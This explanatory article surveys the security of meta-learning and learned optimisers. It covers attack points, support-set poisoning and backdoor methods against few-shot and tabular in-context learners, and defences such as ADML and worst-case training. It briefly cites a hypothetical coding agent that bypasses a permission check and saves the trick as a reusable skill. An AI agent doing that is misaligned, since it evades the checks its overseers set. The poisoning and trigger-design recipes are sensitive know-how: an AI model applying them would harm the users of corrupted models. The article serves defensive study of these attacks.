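# Security of meta-learning and learned optimisers against manipulation of the learning algorithm

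## What is a learned improvement algorithm, and where can an attacker reach it?

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new tasks faster or better. In ordinary machine learning, a person designs the learning algorithm and a computer applies it to data. The standard algorithm is gradient descent. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error (its "loss") rises fastest, moves the model's parameters a small step the other way, and repeats this thousands of times. In meta-learning, training also sets some or all of the algorithm. It may set the model's initial parameters, the size and direction of each step, or the entire procedure that produces a model from data. Researchers wrote about the idea in the 1980s, and it spread through deep learning after 2016.

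A learned improvement algorithm gives an attacker more to target than gradient descent, which fits on one line and which anyone can check. The learned algorithm is a file of numbers whose behaviour depends on the tasks, scores and code used to train it. An attacker who corrupts any of these may influence every model the algorithm later produces.

### Two loops

Suppose a classifier must learn five new classes of object from five labelled photographs of each. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* that simply retraining a model on so little data would make it overfit badly, so that it memorised the twenty-five photographs and failed on new ones.

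A meta-learner overcomes this by practising on many small tasks. During meta-training, a program picks five classes at random from a large labelled collection. It takes five images of each class as the support set and further images of the same classes as the query set. The meta-learner builds a classifier from the support set, and the query set is used to measure how well that classifier works. The program then repeats the process with another five classes, many thousands of times. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) describe whole tasks as the training examples, with the test error on each task serving as the training error for meta-training. The task in this running example is called "five-way five-shot".

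The learning on a single task is the inner loop. The outer loop changes the learning procedure according to how well the inner loop did. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, write adaptation, the use of a finished meta-learner on a new task, as a function:

φ = f_θ(D)

D is the support set (the twenty-five photographs), θ is whatever meta-training has learned, and φ is the set of parameters of the classifier that comes out. The outer loop searches for the θ that minimises the outer objective:

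average over tasks of L(φ; Q), where φ = f_θ(D)

Q is the query set and L is the loss on it. Once meta-training ends, θ normally stays fixed and only D changes between uses.

Many meta-learners reach φ in steps, and a second formula describes each step:

w(t+1) = w(t) − U(g(t); θ)

Here w(t) is the model's parameters after t steps, g(t) is the gradient at that point, and U is the update rule. In plain gradient descent, U is the gradient times a step size that a person picks. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaces this rule with a neural network whose own parameters are θ. Running the formula for N steps on the data D gives w(N), which is the φ of the first formula. *Learning to Optimize* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) describes a general version in which the rule can use anything available at step t, including all earlier parameters and gradients.

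### What the learned part can be

The simplest thing to learn is a starting point. In MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues, θ is a full set of initial weights. The classifier takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps from θ on the twenty-five images. The outer loop then measures the query loss at the resulting weights and updates θ to lower it. This update requires differentiating through the classifier's gradient steps, which takes extra computation. Finn and colleagues describe the result as parameters to which the losses of new tasks are highly sensitive, so that a small change based on a few examples produces a large improvement. That sensitivity might worry a security researcher, because a few bad examples may also change the model a lot.

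*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile, which finds a starting point with less computation. Reptile trains on one task for several steps, moves the starting weights θ a fraction ε of the way towards the trained weights φ, θ ← θ + ε(φ − θ), then repeats this on the next task. With only one training step per task, this would be ordinary training on a mixture of all the tasks. With more steps, the update has an extra term that favours starting points where gradients from different batches of the same task point the same way, so that learning from one batch helps with the next. In the paper's toy example, each task is to fit a sine wave of random height and phase. These waves average to zero everywhere, so ordinary training on the mixture learns to output zero. Reptile's starting point also outputs roughly zero before it sees any data,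 but after 32 gradient steps on ten points the network fits the right wave. What the model learned in meta-training therefore barely shows in its outputs until it starts adapting, and a test of the unadapted model could miss it.

Prototypical networks, from Snell and colleagues, take no gradient steps on the new task. Here θ is a network that maps each image to a point in a feature space. The meta-learner averages the five points of each class, and a new image gets the highest probability for the class whose average is nearest. On miniImageNet, a standard collection of 100 classes, Snell and colleagues trained the network on 64 classes and tested it on 20 it had never seen. It reached 68.2% accuracy with five images per class and 49.4% with one, where guessing would give 20%. An attacker who shifts one of the five points shifts the class average by a fifth as much, compared with a six-hundredth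 if the class had 600 images. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) notes more generally that scarce data leaves few-shot learners more open to attack.

In other designs, a network outputs parameters or serves in their place. In VeLO, the learned optimiser that Metz and colleagues built, one network reads summary statistics about each block of weights in the model under training and outputs the parameters of a much smaller network that computes the updates. For few-shot classification, Xu and colleagues describe SNAIL, a network that reads the labelled images one after another, then a query image, and outputs the query's label. The labelled images themselves act as the parameters of the adapted classifier. As Nichol and colleagues note, a MAML learner given unfamiliar data still falls back on sensible gradient descent. A mapping learned end to end is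 more flexible but has no such fallback.

A learned optimiser puts θ inside the update rule U. The usual design applies one small network separately to every parameter of the model under training, so the same rule works for models of any size. Much of what these networks learn is familiar. In 2021 Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues analysed optimisers they had trained on four problems, ranging from linear regression to recognising handwritten digits, in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They found momentum (carrying over speed from earlier steps), gradient clipping (capping the effect of very large gradients) and schedules that change the step size over time. This is only partly reassuring, because the problems were small and the analysis needed purpose-built tools.

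The outer objective also affects how a learned optimiser behaves. Metz and colleagues scored VeLO on the loss at the end of training, because this gave lower final losses than scoring the average loss during training. They warn that, as a result, VeLO may let the loss plateau, or in extreme cases rise, partway through a run. An engineer could hardly tell this behaviour from sabotage by the loss curve alone. Chen and colleagues note that a rule learned without a classical method as its basis lacks the convergence guarantees of hand-designed methods and can overfit to its training tasks.

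In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the learned part of the algorithm can cover more than the update step. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes DiscoRL, whose meta-trained network produces targets for the agent's choice of actions along with predictions of value. Such a rule partly determines what the agent learns to do, as well as how fast it learns.

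Two newer kinds of learning fit the scheme more loosely. When a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning), D is the set of examples, θ is the model's weights, and φ is only a pattern of internal activity that disappears when the conversation ends. Nichol and colleagues describe older recurrent networks that learned in much the same way, with no gradient descent at test time, but those networks were trained on an explicit distribution of learning tasks. A language model's basic training is to predict the next word, and the ability to learn from examples is a by-product, so that ability has no outer objective in the strict sense.

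The other loose fit is the self-evolving agent, a language-model agent that stores lessons, skills or code from experience and reuses them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a state, an updater that proposes changes to it, and an evaluator that guides which changes to keep. The state covers the model's parameters, the computing environment, and the agent's memory, skills, tools and workflows. Experience corresponds to D and the stored skills to φ, but much of the rest fits badly. The changes are often text or code, made without gradients. Each round also starts from the result of the last, so training and use may not be clearly separate, and some agents can even revise the updater.

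### Where learned optimisers stand

VeLO was the first serious attempt at a general-purpose learned optimiser. Its meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip), partly because Metz and colleagues trained each practice model to completion every time they evaluated a candidate θ. VeLO trained faster than Adam, the most common hand-designed optimiser, on all 83 small tasks in their benchmark, even with Adam's step size tuned for each task. It was more than four times faster on about half of them. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a later re-evaluation, pointed out that the user must tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training run will last. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, called VeLO the best-performing public learned optimiser to date but observed that the community seldom used it.

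Meta-training now takes far less compute. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained a much smaller rule in 4.5 GPU-hours, using only four image datasets shrunk to 8×8 pixels. They then used it to train GPT-3 XL, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the practice tasks. Training remained stable, and the rule beat both VeLO and AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. They report that VeLO fails to generalise beyond about 600 million parameters. Celo2 succeeds partly because it learns less. It rescales every update to a standard size and lets the user set the step size, which VeLO learns.

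This may also explain a result that favours VeLO over Celo2. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) compared learned optimisers on twelve smaller tasks without tuning them for each task. VeLO performed 4.46% better than Adam at its default settings, and Celo2 performed 6.01% worse. On one image task, VeLO reached 35.2% accuracy and Celo2 reached 15.9%. Moudgil and colleagues, by contrast, had tried seven step sizes per task and kept the best. So Celo2's advantage over VeLO holds for large models and a tuned step size, but not in general.

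In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) changed Celo2's meta-training to focus more on the late stages of a run, where learned optimisers tend to go wrong. With under seven GPU-hours of meta-training, the new version beat well-tuned AdamW on every task they tried. It also beat Muon, a strong recent hand-designed optimiser, on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon still had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues say that hand-designed optimisers remain dominant in practice. Choi and colleagues meta-trained their own optimiser in 0.87 GPU-hours.

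Few important models depend on a learned optimiser today, so an attack on one would affect few of them. But learned optimisers have become much easier to make. In 2022 only an organisation with thousands of TPUs could train one like VeLO, and now one person with a rented GPU can train something comparable in an afternoon. An attacker could use this to prepare a malicious optimiser, and a cautious user could equally use it to avoid trusting a stranger's.

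### Five places to attack

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker changes and what the attacker knows. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input, such as a query photograph, so that a sound classifier gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data a system learns from in order to change what it learns. If someone doctors one of the twenty-five support photographs, φ itself comes out wrong, and the classifier may then misclassify unaltered photographs. Xu and colleagues consider poisoning more dangerous because the attacker can ruin the classifier without seeing or modifying any test images.

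A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might work normally until a small yellow square appears in the corner of a picture. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning or by editing θ directly. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's parameters and procedure, as Xu and colleagues assume in their experiments. This assumption is realistic for learned optimisers because developers publish the weights. The PyLO library of Janson and colleagues, for instance, downloads them automatically from a public website.

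Evasion does not change the learning process, but an attacker who wants to corrupt that process can target five places. The access and reach given for each are inferred from how the two loops work, not from real incidents.

| Attack point | Who could have access | Later models that one corruption would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Support examples (D) | Anyone who supplies or labels the few examples: users, contractors, owners of websites that the examples come from | One adapted model, or a few if people reuse the same examples |
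| Meta-training tasks | Contributors to shared datasets, partners in joint training, staff who assemble the tasks | Potentially every model that the meta-learner later produces |
| Outer objective | Developers, anyone who can edit the training code, suppliers of the query sets that determine the score | Every model that the meta-learner later produces |
| Stored rule (θ) | Whoever trains, hosts or repackages the file, or breaks into the place where it sits | Every model that anyone trains or adapts with that copy |
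| Feedback that scores improvements | Users who rate results, authors of tests, operators of tools and sites that an agent relies on, sometimes the agent itself | Every later version that inherits the accepted change |

Support examples are the easiest part for an attacker to reach, but corrupting them does the least damage. They come from outside almost by design, because a few-shot learner is meant to accept new data from whoever has some. A bad set of photographs spoils one classifier, and the next user starts again from a clean θ. Few people can write to θ itself, but a corrupted copy would pass its fault on to every classifier adapted from it.

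An attack with wide reach can still have a weak effect. A single corrupted meta-training task, for example, is mixed with thousands of clean ones. When training VeLO, Metz and colleagues also rescaled the gradient from each task to the same length before averaging. They did this because losses vary greatly in size between tasks, but it would also stop a corrupted task from dominating the average with a very large gradient. It would not limit the combined influence of many corrupted tasks.

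The outer objective and the feedback row both concern scores, but the outer objective shapes θ only during meta-training. Feedback affects a system for as long as it keeps improving itself, so an error can compound. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary coding agents that happen to find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One uses the trick once and keeps nothing. The other earns a high score for the finished task, saves the trick as a skill and reuses it in later jobs, and a new model trained on records of those jobs may learn it too. By then, deleting the original input would not remove the behaviour.

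## Can a few altered examples make a meta-learner learn the wrong thing?

An attacker who uses evasion to fool a finished classifier must alter one picture for every mistake. Poisoning the support set can do much more damage, because a few altered photographs may make the classifier unreliable on every unaltered photograph it classifies later. The attacker needs no access to the system once adaptation is over.

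The damage depends mainly on how much the attacker knows about the target and whether they can change labels as well as pictures.

### How far one example moves the boundary

Suppose a prototypical network reduces each photograph to a single number instead of a long list of features. The five support photographs of class A all map to 0, and the average of class B is 10. The network assigns a new photograph to the class with the nearer average, so the boundary between the classes is at 5.

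Now an attacker alters one photograph of class A so that it lands at −25. The average of class A drops to −5 and the boundary moves to 2.5. An unaltered photograph of class A that lands at 3 or 4 is now classified as B. Pushing one example away from B causes this error because it pulls A's average away from where A's other photographs lie, and the boundary moves with the average.

If class A had 100 support photographs, the same alteration would shift its average only to −0.25 and the boundary to 4.875. In general, moving one of n examples by a distance d moves the boundary by d/(2n). To bring the boundary to 2.5 again, the attacker would have to push one photograph to −500 or make the same alteration to twenty of them.

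The example makes two simplifications. It lets the attacker move a photograph to any number, whereas most published attacks allow only pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. It also assumes that the network maps a photograph to the same number whatever else is in the support set. Many newer meta-learners adjust their features to the support set, so an altered photograph can also change how the network maps the others.

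### MetaAttacker

In 2020 Xu and colleagues built an attack called MetaAttacker, which searches for harmful changes automatically. In its untargeted form, the attacker wants the adapted classifier to fail as widely as possible. The ideal objective is to find an altered support set D′, close to the original D, that solves

maximise L(φ′; Q), where φ′ = f_θ(D′)

Meta-training adjusted θ to bring this query loss down. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the photographs to push it up.

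The attacker does not have Q, and the photographs that the victim will want to classify may not exist yet. MetaAttacker therefore uses the training loss, which the attacker can compute, in place of the test loss. This substitute is sensible because the support and query photographs show the same classes, but it is rough. A classifier easily overfits twenty-five photographs, so an attack that succeeds on the training loss might work less well on the test loss.

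A targeted attack aims to cause a specific mistake chosen by the attacker, rather than general failure. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) describes one version of this aim, in which the attacker replaces the support images of a single class. The replacements still look like that class, and the classifier still groups them with one another, but it assigns genuine new images of the class to some other class. This attack is harder to notice than general failure because the classifier may still work on the other classes.

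Xu and colleagues tried MetaAttacker on MAML, SNAIL and prototypical networks, and found that small changes to the support set could break meta-learners of this kind. MAML adapts by gradient descent from a deliberately sensitive starting point, but that sensitivity alone doesn't explain the weakness, because SNAIL simply reads the labelled images in sequence and prototypical networks only average features. All three are smooth functions from a support set to a classifier, so someone who has θ can calculate how each pixel in the support set affects the result.

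That need for white-box access is the main limit of the study.

### Altering the support set as a whole

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) extended the idea in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* and found where it stops working. They had introduced their attack, adversarial support poisoning, in a 2021 workshop paper, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, which also proposed a form of adversarial training against it.

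Their attacker collects some labelled images of the same classes as a practice query set and optimises against those rather than relying on the training loss. The attacker hopes the damage will carry over to unseen images. The objective is the one above, with the practice set in place of Q and a cap on how much any pixel may change.

The attack begins by adding a little random noise to the chosen support images. It lets the meta-learner adapt to the altered set and measures the resulting classifier's loss on the practice queries. It then works backwards through the classifier's parameters and the adaptation that produced them to compute how the loss depends on each pixel of the altered images. It nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats the cycle, 100 times in the main experiment. MAML's outer loop also differentiates through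 adaptation, but it adjusts θ to lower the loss instead of adjusting the data to raise it.

The attacker optimises all the altered images against a single loss, so together they can mislead the classifier even if none of them would fool it individually. Oldewage and colleagues expected this to be a large advantage over a simpler method, which they call the swap attack. In a swap attack, the meta-learner first adapts to clean images. The attacker then alters each image separately to fool the resulting classifier, and puts the altered images in the support set under their correct labels. This takes much less computation because the attacker never has to differentiate through adaptation.

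Oldewage and colleagues mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, a meta-learner in which one network uses the support set to adjust another network's image-processing layers to the task. The classifier then compares class averages. The researchers tested it on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark built from several image collections, whose support sets can hold up to 500 images. The attacker altered 20% of each class's examples, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range.

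With full access to the target, the joint attack was far stronger than the swap attack. On aircraft images, it cut accuracy on unseen queries from 78.5% to 7.2%, while the swap attack cut it only to 65.3%. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 14.8% under the joint attack and to 42.8% under the swap attack. The joint attack did the least damage on handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 68.9%. Aircraft accuracy on the practice queries fell to zero, so the attack did overfit somewhat to those images, but most of the damage carried over to unseen queries.

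### When the attacker does not have the model

The results change when the attacker has to prepare the images on a stand-in model. Oldewage and colleagues kept the type of meta-learner fixed and changed only the feature extractor, the network that turns an image into features. One target was the same extractor with its task-specific adjustments switched off, and the other was an extractor of the same architecture trained separately on the same data under similar conditions. The figures below are for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, with half of the support set altered and a much looser cap on pixel changes (30% of the range).

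| Target | Accuracy without attack | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used to prepare the attack | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Same extractor, adjustments off | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Separately trained extractor | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The joint attack takes more computation than the other attack but no longer outperformed it, and it did worse on the first of the two new targets. In a similar ImageNet test with smaller changes, the joint attack cut the separately trained target's accuracy from 45.7% to 41.8%, while the swap attack cut it to 35.7%.

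This result surprised Oldewage and colleagues because ordinary adversarial images are known to transfer well between classifiers. They considered whether the stand-in and the target might have different class boundaries, or whether the attack might overfit to the stand-in and the particular clean images around it. To address these possibilities, they relabelled the stand-in's support set with the target's own predictions, swapped clean images in and out during the search, randomly switched off parts of the stand-in, and started the search from ordinary adversarial images. None of these changes gave the joint attack a significant advantage over the swap attack, but relabelling helped both. With it, the joint attack lowered the separately trained target's accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%, and the swap attack lowered it to 21.4%.

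The elaborate method is probably not worth the effort for an attacker without white-box access. Such an attacker does best by using ordinary adversarial images, altering a large share of the support set and, if possible, querying the target first. Even then, the damage is partial. In one variation, altering 20% of the support set reduced accuracy on the separately trained extractor from 55.1% to 51.7% under the joint attack and to 48.4% under the swap attack. A user might never notice a loss that small.

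This is reassuring only about attackers who keep the labels correct and the pictures natural-looking. A recent experiment on tables of data shows that an attacker who can write a false label needs no gradients. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of synthetic tables. Given a new table, they read its labelled rows and predict the label of another row in one pass, with no further training. The labelled rows are therefore a support set, though often a large one.

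*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested two such models, TabICL and TabPFN, on 30 datasets with up to 2,400 labelled rows. To make the model mislabel a particular row, the attacker overwrites a random labelled row with an exact copy of the target row and gives the copy the wrong label. A single copy flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions on the targeted rows and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the true label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the flips. Performance on other rows hardly changed.

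Earlier research had found that a nearest-average rule reproduces most of TabICL's predictions when nobody is attacking it. One false row among hundreds or thousands should barely change a class average, but it moved the target row towards the average of the wrong class, because in TabICL the features of the row under test also depend on the labelled rows. In TabPFN, which takes a weighted vote over the labelled rows, the false copy drew extra weight to genuine rows of the wrong class. Alparslan also trained conventional models on the same poisoned rows. A random forest's prediction flipped almost every time and a logistic regression's hardly ever did, so the weakness is not unique to meta-learned systems. But in a meta-learned system, a false row in a live table takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

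The attacker must know the target row exactly and be able to write to the table, and a simple search for duplicates would catch the attack. Alparslan chose this conspicuous form on purpose. Still, the attack is a reason to assume that an attacker may change labels. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* does so by allowing arbitrary changes to a fixed number of support examples in its proofs about a classifier.

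### Unaltered photographs can do it too

*On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) studied how much a meta-learner's accuracy depends on which unaltered, correctly labelled photographs make up its support set.

Each task has 400 candidate photographs per class, plus 200 per class to measure accuracy. The search starts from a random support set and goes through it one photograph at a time, trying every candidate in that place and keeping the one that gives the lowest accuracy. In one run with a single photograph per class, the worst picture of a snail brought accuracy down to 53.8%, and adding the worst red pepper brought it to 37%. After the search had also chosen a bed, a plain and a telephone, accuracy was 2.9%, where guessing would give 20%. The same search can instead look for the photographs that give the highest accuracy.

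These are some of the results on CIFAR-FS, a five-way benchmark made from CIFAR-100:

| Meta-learner | Photographs per class | Worst found | Average | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | 5.9% | 56.5% | 80.0% |
| MAML | 5 | 13.9% | 70.5% | 85.2% |
| MAML | 10 | 26.3% | 70.9% | 85.8% |
| Prototypical networks | 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| Prototypical networks | 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
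| Prototypical networks | 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |

The four other meta-learners they tested showed similar gaps. The search is greedy, so even worse support sets may exist.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the search does not just find mislabelled or bizarre pictures. Most of the worst photographs look like fair examples of their class, and the search still works when it has to find ten different bad ones per class. In one task, once the worst photographs had been chosen for the first two classes, no choice for the third could bring accuracy above 50%. Bad photographs are uncommon, or average accuracy would be much lower, but there are still many of them.

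They attribute this to the gap between classes. On one test task where the worst five photographs gave 2.9% accuracy, a linear classifier using the same features and all 400 photographs per class reached 94.3%, so the features did separate the classes. With only one example per class, though, the boundary falls halfway between two points. If both points lie at odd edges of their clusters, the boundary can cut through both clusters. The features had 2,560 dimensions, so a photograph can be atypical in many directions.

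Agarwal and colleagues support this with a theorem about two round, bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions. If the distance between the clusters grows in proportion to d, a boundary drawn from one random point of each will almost certainly classify nearly everything correctly. The theorem shows that a wide gap is enough for safety, but not that a narrower one is unsafe, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments. Agarwal and colleagues also tried training on worst-case support sets, which helped on the training classes but not on new ones.

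An attacker might therefore do harm just by influencing which real photographs someone picks. Checking for tampering would not reveal the attack, because the photographs are unaltered. The attacker does need to know which photographs are bad, however, and the search found them by running the target thousands of times on labelled test images. Someone without that access would be partly guessing. Ordinary carelessness may be a more common problem than attacks. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025) found that accuracy falls sharply as more of the support images have cluttered backgrounds or show things outside the intended classes.

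Larger support sets seem much less fragile. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well TabICL and TabPFN-2.5 could tell attacks from harmless connections when given 2,000 labelled records of network traffic. The attacker could only choose which genuine records to include, and favoured those closest to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even when these records made up a fifth of the total.

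The two results are compatible. Two thousand examples are far more than five or fifty, and the models were already almost perfect on this traffic, which suggests a wide gap between the classes. Nassiri and colleagues also ranked records by a simple distance, while Agarwal and colleagues searched directly for the lowest accuracy. Such a search might still find records that lower accuracy more.

### Backdoors in a handful of examples

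The attacks described so far either ruin a classifier or flip one chosen answer. A backdoor is subtler, since the classifier has to work normally until the trigger appears. Few-shot learning at first seemed as though it might be naturally resistant. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried six well-known backdoor methods on five-way five-shot tasks, and none worked reliably while preserving normal accuracy.

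Overfitting makes it hard to plant a backdoor in a classifier that learns from only five pictures per class. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the model sees thousands of clean pictures and perhaps a hundred with the trigger, enough to learn both the class and the trigger. Five pictures are too few to learn both. If one carries the trigger, the classifier tends to learn the class and ignore the trigger. If several do, it tends to learn the trigger and get worse at recognising the class. The usual triggers also barely change an image's features, so the classifier has trouble telling pictures with the trigger from clean ones.

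An attacker who mislabels even one picture also risks being noticed, because that picture is a fifth of its class, and anyone looking through the twenty-five photographs will probably spot a wolf labelled "bowl".

Liu and colleagues avoided both problems. They first design a trigger, a small square patch that shifts any picture's features as far as possible when added to it. This makes the trigger easy to learn from little data. They then make faint changes to the support photographs, of at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, without adding the patch itself. The changes pull the features of the attacker's chosen class towards the trigger's features and push those of every other class away from them. All the labels stay correct. The classifier learns that features resembling the trigger belong to the chosen class, and later assigns any picture with the patch to that class.

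The attack was tested on miniImageNet against three learners, including Baseline++, which trains a feature network in advance and then fits only a new final layer to the support set. The success rate is the share of pictures with the patch that the learner assigns to the attacker's class. Without an attack, it is close to 20%, as expected by chance.

| Learner | Success | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack |
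|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 89.1% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
| MAML | 81.2% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 60.1% | 69.9% | 61.6% |

The older methods succeeded only around 20% of the time on prototypical networks, but one of them reached 77.1% on MAML, using a visible trigger and losing more clean accuracy than the new attack. The new attack's losses, up to about eight percentage points, would worry a company with a large test set. Someone with only twenty-five labelled photographs has no such test set and could easily mistake the loss for bad luck, because accuracy varies so much with the choice of photographs.

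The headline figures come from attacks in which the attacker supplies the entire support set. When Liu and colleagues altered only the images of the chosen class, success on Baseline++ fell to 54.0%. The patch also covers nearly 4% of each image, and success fell to 36.6% when they shrank it to about 0.5%.

As with adversarial support poisoning, the bigger limit is that the attack needs white-box access. The attacker must have the same pre-trained feature network that the victim will use, because the attack fits the trigger and the faint changes to that network's features. When Liu and colleagues prepared the photographs on one network and used them on another, success averaged about 20%, which is no better than chance in a five-way task. Preparing them on several networks at once raised the average to just over 40%.

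How reassuring this is depends on where people get their feature networks. Many few-shot classifiers use a public model, which an attacker can also download. Liu and colleagues tested their attack on four image encoders from CLIP, OpenAI's public model for matching pictures with text. The success rate ranged from 81.8% to 99.9%, and for three of the four encoders it was higher than the 89.1% on their own smaller network. They suggest that CLIP separates classes so well that a trigger can easily stand apart from all of them. If so, the wide gaps between classes that should protect a learner from badly chosen photographs also make a backdoor easier to plant.

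Backdoors get easier to plant as the number of examples grows. *BAPLe*, a 2024 attack on medical image models, works while the user trains a small set of extra inputs and keeps the model frozen. On one dataset, it needed 8 poisoned samples out of 288 to succeed more than 90% of the time.

An attacker who has thousands of examples and can falsify labels does not need access to the model either. Nassiri and colleagues added a fixed pattern to 10 of their 2,000 traffic records and labelled those 10 harmless. When malicious records carried the same pattern, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. The pattern set some measurements to ten standard deviations above their average, so a basic check for extreme values would probably have caught it.

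## Which defences hold when the examples are poisoned?

Researchers use the phrase "robust few-shot learning" for two different aims, and a learner can do well at one and badly at the other. The first is defence against evasion, where the adapted classifier still works when someone alters the photograph it has to classify. The second is defence against poisoning, where the adaptation step still produces a good classifier when someone alters the support photographs.

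In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) proposed adversarial querying, a defence against evasion. Each round of meta-training adapts the model to a clean support set, alters the query photographs to raise the loss as much as possible, and then updates θ to reduce that loss. They tested the method on R2-D2, a meta-learner that fits only a final linear layer to the support set. On five-way five-shot miniImageNet tasks with new classes, an ordinary R2-D2 classified 73.0% of clean test photographs correctly and none of the altered ones. Adversarial querying raised accuracy on altered photographs to 31.5% but lowered accuracy on clean ones to 57.9%.

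Training altered the queries but left the support set clean, because the altered queries are what prepare the learner for altered test photographs. When the support set was altered as well, MAML's accuracy on altered test photographs was 22.6% instead of 23.1%. This is a good reason to leave the support set clean when defending against evasion, but not when defending against poisoning.

### ADML

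ADML, an earlier method from *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018), addressed both aims. It extended MAML by making an altered copy of every support and query image during meta-training. It made each copy in one step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raised the loss.

In the inner loop, ADML adapts twice from the same starting point, once on the altered support photographs and once on the clean ones. To train against poisoning, the outer loop tests the classifier that learned from altered photographs on clean queries. It also tests the classifier that learned from clean photographs on altered queries, to train against evasion. It then updates θ to lower both losses.

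Yin and colleagues tested ADML on miniImageNet and CIFAR-100. They compared it with ordinary MAML and with a simpler defence that mixes clean and altered photographs together in both loops. These are the accuracies on five-way five-shot miniImageNet tasks:

| Support photographs | Test photographs | MAML | MAML with mixed data | ADML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 61.5% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
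| Altered | Clean | 41.5% | 43.2% | 58.1% |
| Clean | Altered | 36.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% |
| Altered | Altered | 45.5% | 52.1% | 55.3% |

The learner trained on mixed data performs fairly well when both the support and query sets are altered, probably because it learns from altered photographs to recognise other altered photographs. It performs much worse when only one set is altered, as in a real poisoning or evasion attack.

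However, the attack in these tests was weak. When Goldblum and colleagues altered the test photographs in 20 small steps instead of one, ADML classified only 18.5% of them correctly.

The evidence on poisoning is better but incomplete. Goldblum and colleagues tried adapting models on altered support photographs as a possible defence, which also serves as a mild poisoning test. Ordinary MAML's accuracy on clean test photographs fell from 60.3% to 32.5%, while ADML's fell only from 47.8% to 47.3%. MAML with adversarial querying stayed at about 33%, although its meta-training included no altered support photographs. A feature network that ignores small pixel changes in query photographs presumably ignores them in support photographs too.

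All these tests altered each support photograph separately, so ADML's 58.1% is no evidence that it would withstand the much stronger joint attack of Oldewage and colleagues.

### Training on the worst photographs

Agarwal and colleagues tried to train the learner to withstand badly chosen but unaltered photographs. They ran their search for the worst support sets during meta-training and trained the learner on those sets.

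The table gives the worst accuracy the search found on CIFAR-FS, with one photograph per class. MetaOptNet, like R2-D2, fits only a final linear classifier. One version of MetaOptNet fits it with ridge regression and the other with a support vector machine (SVM), which maximises the gap on either side of the boundary.

| Learner | Training classes, ordinary training | Training classes, worst-case training | New classes, ordinary training | New classes, worst-case training |
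|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-D2 | 13.8% | 46.3% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| MetaOptNet (ridge) | 77.8% | 90.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| MetaOptNet (SVM) | 9.7% | 93.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The defence nearly eliminated the problem for both versions of MetaOptNet on the training classes, but it did not help on new classes, which few-shot learners are designed to handle. Results on a second benchmark, FC100, followed the same pattern.

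Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to the gaps between classes. Worst-case training packed the photographs of each training class into a tight cluster, far from the others, so any photograph could represent its class. In one task made from training classes, even the worst choice of photographs gave 99.4% accuracy. The clusters of new classes also looked separate, but they were looser and closer together, and in one task made from these classes the worst choice gave 5.7%.

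CIFAR-FS has only 64 training classes, so a network can learn to place photographs of those classes without learning to group photographs of a class it has never seen. Results for the ridge version of MetaOptNet support this explanation. Even with ordinary training, its worst-case accuracy was 77.8% on training classes and 5.2% on new ones.

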